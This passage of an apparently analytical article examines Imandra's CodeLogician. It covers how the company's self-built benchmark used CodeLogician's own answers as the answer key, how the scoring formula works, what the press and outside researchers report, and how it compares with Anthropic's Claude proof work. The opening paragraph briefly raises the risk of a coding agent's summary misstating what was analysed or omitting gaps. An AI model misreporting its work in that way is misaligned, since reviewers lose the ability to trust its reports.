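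Imandra's Ponens records an agent's working session, which partly addresses the risk that the agent's summary misstates what was analysed. Imandra's *For agents* lists "goal contracts, declared gaps, and policy gates before merge" among Ponens's features. Policy gates are rules that a change must satisfy before it joins the main code. A team could use the record to compare the agent's summary with the goals that ImandraX analysed. The comparison is most useful if the record includes ImandraX's original output, since an agent that has misunderstood a result may fail to identify a gap it should declare.

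## The benchmark results and what outsiders have said

Imandra's main evidence that its tools improve on a language model working alone is a benchmark it built itself. The benchmark's public repository, *code-logic-bench*, contains the programs, questions, answers and scores.

The benchmark has 50 Python programs with three questions each. Imandra's staff created the programs, which imitate systems such as a warehouse run by robots, an options trading desk and the safety controls of a nuclear reactor. Each program tracks a changing situation and makes decisions by rules, often with traps such as a gap between two thresholds. CodeLogician is meant for this kind of software, so the results provide little evidence about other code.

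Five language models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok Code Fast 1) answered the questions after reading the source code. To produce CodeLogician's answers, ImandraX analysed an IML version of each program and a language model wrote up the results. Four other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4 Fast) then judged how well the unaided answers matched CodeLogician's. Lin and colleagues averaged the judges' scores, which run from 0 to 1:

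| What the judges scored | Mean score of the unaided models |
|---|---|
| Counting the program's regions | 0.186 |
| Covering all the cases | 0.490 |
| Finding edge cases | 0.597 |
| Stating exact conditions | 0.613 |
| Reaching the right conclusion | 0.635 |
| Identifying where behaviour changes | 0.695 |
| Following the control flow (the order in which a program checks its conditions) | 0.746 |

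Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.601, and GPT-5.2 came next with 0.589.

### Why CodeLogician scores 100%

Lin and colleagues say in their abstract that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in "reasoning accuracy". Imandra's product page, *Logical reasoning for AI coding agents*, ranks "LLM + CodeLogician" first with 100%, compared with 64.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most readers would take the 100% to mean that CodeLogician answered every question correctly.

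The judges used CodeLogician's answers as the answer key, so CodeLogician scores 1.0 by definition and the study didn't measure its accuracy. The advertised gain is 1 minus the unaided models' scores, so it measures how far their answers differed from CodeLogician's. If CodeLogician had got a question wrong, it would still have scored 1.0, and a model that gave the right answer would have lost marks.

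The size of the gap also varies between Imandra's own accounts. It is 40 points in the body of the paper (1 minus the best score of 0.601) and 41 in the abstract. On the product page, the same five models score between 55.0% and 61.7%, which makes the gap 38 to 45 points.

Many of CodeLogician's answers are probably right, because ImandraX checks every case in the formal model. But the answer key's accuracy also depends on the translation from Python and the language model's account of the results. Lin and colleagues plan to supplement the judges with more mechanical checks, such as tests generated from the regions.

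The unaided models also had to work from reading the program alone, whereas a coding agent can normally run it on thousands of inputs and see what happens. A better test of ImandraX's contribution would give one agent CodeLogician and another an ordinary Python interpreter, and mark both against independently established answers.

### The program with 117 regions

One of the 50 programs decides whether to approve a transport route and whether to activate emergency routing, based on the type of transport, the cargo, the weather and the political situation. The models had to estimate how many distinct routing scenarios exist for sea transport during political tensions, sanctions or war. ImandraX found 117. The models' estimates were 3 from GPT-5.2, 14 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 each from Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and 60 from Gemini 3 Pro.

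The estimate of 15 is three levels of political risk multiplied by five kinds of weather, and the estimate of 60 also includes four types of cargo. Neither count includes the numerical thresholds. In one region, for example, emergency routing depends on whether the cargo is worth more than 100,000, and a tester who ignored that threshold could miss a change in the program's behaviour.

The scoring formula makes it hard to tell a poor estimate from a terrible one:

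score = 1 / (1 + log₂(difference + 1))

The difference is between the model's estimate and ImandraX's count. For GPT-5.2's estimate of 3, the difference is 114. The base-2 logarithm of 115 is about 6.85, so the score is 1/7.85, or about 0.13. For Gemini's estimate of 60, the difference is 57 and the score is about 0.15. Gemini's estimate was 20 times as large as GPT-5.2's but scored only about 0.02 higher. Even an estimate of 110 would have scored only 0.25.

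Lin and colleagues say they used a logarithm because being wrong by orders of magnitude is worse than being wrong by a small amount. But the formula uses the absolute difference, so the same proportional error lowers the score more in a large program. A model that counts 2 regions out of 4 scores 0.39, while one that counts 60 out of 117 scores 0.15.

The question also doesn't define a scenario, and ImandraX's count depends on whether it merges regions that have the same result. A model that had read only the Python code couldn't know which convention the judges would apply. But counting explains only part of the models' shortfall. A simple average of the seven mean scores is about 0.57, and leaving out the counting score raises it only to 0.63.

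The models did much better on the other two questions about this program. One was whether the program could ever reject air transport for standard cargo. It can, but only when there is a hurricane and either sanctions or a war zone. All five models found both cases, which are explicit in the code.

The remaining question was whether an approved air route always gets emergency routing if the cargo is worth more than 100,000 and has a time limit below 24. Emergency routing requires three of four conditions, and two are given in the question. A third is a journey time below 72 hours. The basic time by air is 8 hours and delays can at most triple it, to 24, so this condition always holds and the answer is yes.

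ImandraX proved this, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also got it right. Claude Opus 4.5 first answered no, then worked out the longest possible flight and corrected itself. Grok Code Fast 1 answered no. The paper doesn't give Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer.

Lin and colleagues conclude that such limitations are "fundamental to current LLM architectures". That is a strong conclusion, given that at least three of the five models reached the right answer unaided. The example better supports the weaker claim that a user who sees one confident answer can't tell whether the model got the arithmetic right.

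Grok raised a false alarm when it said a rule could fail, because the rule always held. The paper's two other detailed examples of wrong conclusions, about a data protection system and a self-driving car, were also false alarms. Lin and colleagues warn that such errors could leave critical vulnerabilities undiscovered until after an incident, but a false alarm is more likely to waste a programmer's time.

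### The 60% and 96% figures

In PYMNTS, Passmore said that around 60% of AI-generated code has bugs and that 96% of the code was correct after three rounds with CodeLogician. If both figures refer to the same set of programs, CodeLogician would have to repair about 56 of every 60 faulty ones.

The figures can't come from code-logic-bench, which tests answers about programs and involves no repairs. Because the article cites no study, a buyer can't know who wrote the code, what counted as a bug or how anyone decided the repaired code was correct.

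### Can language models reason reliably?

Imandra's case for its engine depends on the premise that LLMs can't reason reliably. When FIX Wizard came out in 2024, Ignatovich told The TRADE that LLMs are "incapable of reliable reasoning". The following year, Passmore told PYMNTS that LLMs on their own "cannot be trusted to reliably reason".

Work published in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with the stronger of these statements. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million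 lines.

According to the article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian news site OpenNET, the method began by automatically turning each existing test into a formal statement. Claude then used Rocq, an open-source proof checker, to prove that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 MB. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the generated inputs had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

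These proofs are limited in similar ways to ImandraX's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test entry points and assume a modelled processor and operating system. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But the method isn't restricted to crashes, since Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published specification.

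In Imandra's design, the language model translates and the engine reasons, whereas in the Anthropic project Claude did the reasoning and Rocq checked it. Language models can evidently produce long, correct chains of logic, but not on every attempt, so something still has to reject the failures. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

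This supports Imandra's view that a language model needs an external check, but the check doesn't have to come from Imandra. Kleppmann relies on the checker being a small, verified program, and Imandra's documentation describes no equivalent for ImandraX. Unlike a plain proof checker, ImandraX searches for proofs and counterexamples by itself and can list a program's regions. That advantage is worth less if a language model can write the proofs. In the Anthropic project, a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET.

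Programmers are also starting to use other tools to do what CodeLogician does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of Anthropic's software kits into Lean, a proof language, and sometimes into TLA+, a language for modelling systems. This produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

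Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that a run like this doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model, assumptions and specification. They write for Runtime Verification, another company in the field, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But it fits Imandra's own Stripe experiment, where ImandraX worked as intended and Claude wrote a wrong goal.

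Lin and colleagues designed CodeLogician to work with reasoning engines besides ImandraX, and they mention tools such as TLA+ as possible additions.

### Is formalizing ordinary code practical?

Ugare and Chandra (2026), two researchers at Meta, argue in *Agentic Code Reasoning* that fully formal methods require a formal account of what every construct in a programming language means. They call this "impractical for arbitrary repository code", which may combine several languages and frameworks.

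Their alternative is a template that a language model has to fill in. The model states its premises, traces each test through the code and only then draws a conclusion. In the main experiment, an agent that could read the whole project but not run it had to decide whether two patches (proposed code changes) would give the same test results. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time without the template and 88.8% with it, though it took nearly three times as many steps with the template. On 200 patches written by another AI agent, the template raised Claude's accuracy from 87% to 93%. Ugare and Chandra got the correct answers by running the tests, whereas Imandra's answer key came from the method it was promoting.

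One of their examples involves two patches to Django, a web framework, that were supposed to print years as two digits. Without the template, the model judged them equivalent because it took `format` to be Python's built-in function. Django's file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so one of the patches crashes. With the template, the model looked up the definition and found the difference. A language model translating this code into IML could make the same mistake, and ImandraX would then reason correctly about Python's built-in `format` instead of Django's.

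At 93% accuracy, 14 of 200 answers are wrong, and nothing marks which ones. Some errors arose because the model guessed what a library function did from its name. CodeLogician can represent such a function as opaque, which avoids the guess but limits what ImandraX can prove.

Other evidence also suggests that coding agents benefit from more structure. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that agents fixing bugs reasoned about the code in about 67% of runs, spontaneously rather than systematically, and that this reasoning correlated strongly with success. The finding supports the need for a way to make agents structure their reasoning, which is how Imandra sells CodeLogician. The Meta results suggest that a well-designed prompt can meet part of that need without a reasoning engine.

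Imandra doesn't claim to handle arbitrary repositories. On its product page, it says CodeLogician is for code that encodes "rules, states, or business logic", and that language models alone are great for simple scripts, data transformations and screen layouts. This answers much of the objection, but business logic often depends on the same frameworks and libraries that are hard to formalize.

The Anthropic project avoided the problem by working on compiled code, where a formal description of one processor's instructions applies no matter which language the programmer used. This approach works well for a property such as "the program never crashes", which means the same thing for every program. Rules about trading fees differ between exchanges, so someone still has to write a formal version of each exchange's rules.

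### Press coverage and independent evaluation

Most of the press coverage repeats the company's account. The TRADE's article on FIX Wizard quotes only the two founders, and repeats in the magazine's own voice the claim that the product has "verifiable audit trails that meet regulatory requirements". It also includes Ignatovich's statement that an Imandra product supervises exchange systems handling around 25% of European share trading volume, but no comment from any exchange.

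A PYMNTS article discusses Imandra alongside Amazon, which also combines language models with automated reasoning. Amazon's investment is a sign that the general approach is worth pursuing, but it isn't evidence about Imandra's products. Passmore is the only person interviewed in the article.

CodeLogician analyses a formal model of a program and doesn't look inside the language model. SiliconANGLE's *Imandra’s new AI coding assistant CodeLogician uses ‘reasoning’* (2025) wrongly says that it analyses "all of the possible states and behaviors of an LLM" and so understands "what the underlying LLM is thinking". Imandra's press release of the same day correctly described the analysis as one of application software. The article's mistake is serious because readers might credit Imandra with the far greater achievement of checking a language model's thoughts.

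There appears to be no published independent evaluation of CodeLogician, though individual developers may have described their experiences informally. Imandra's user forum contains little feedback. The January 2026 post announcing the benchmark had 513 views and no replies by June, according to the forum's index page.

Formal verification is getting much more attention. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says the number of startups in the field has soared, and points to Theorem and to Harmonic, which verifies C programs and hardware designs. He is optimistic about the technique, but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems described that way can still have bugs.

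An independent trial would also have to compare CodeLogician with simpler ways of using the same language model. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) reported a test of four ways of using LLMs to find logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The simplest methods worked best at finding these bugs, which CodeLogician is also meant to catch.
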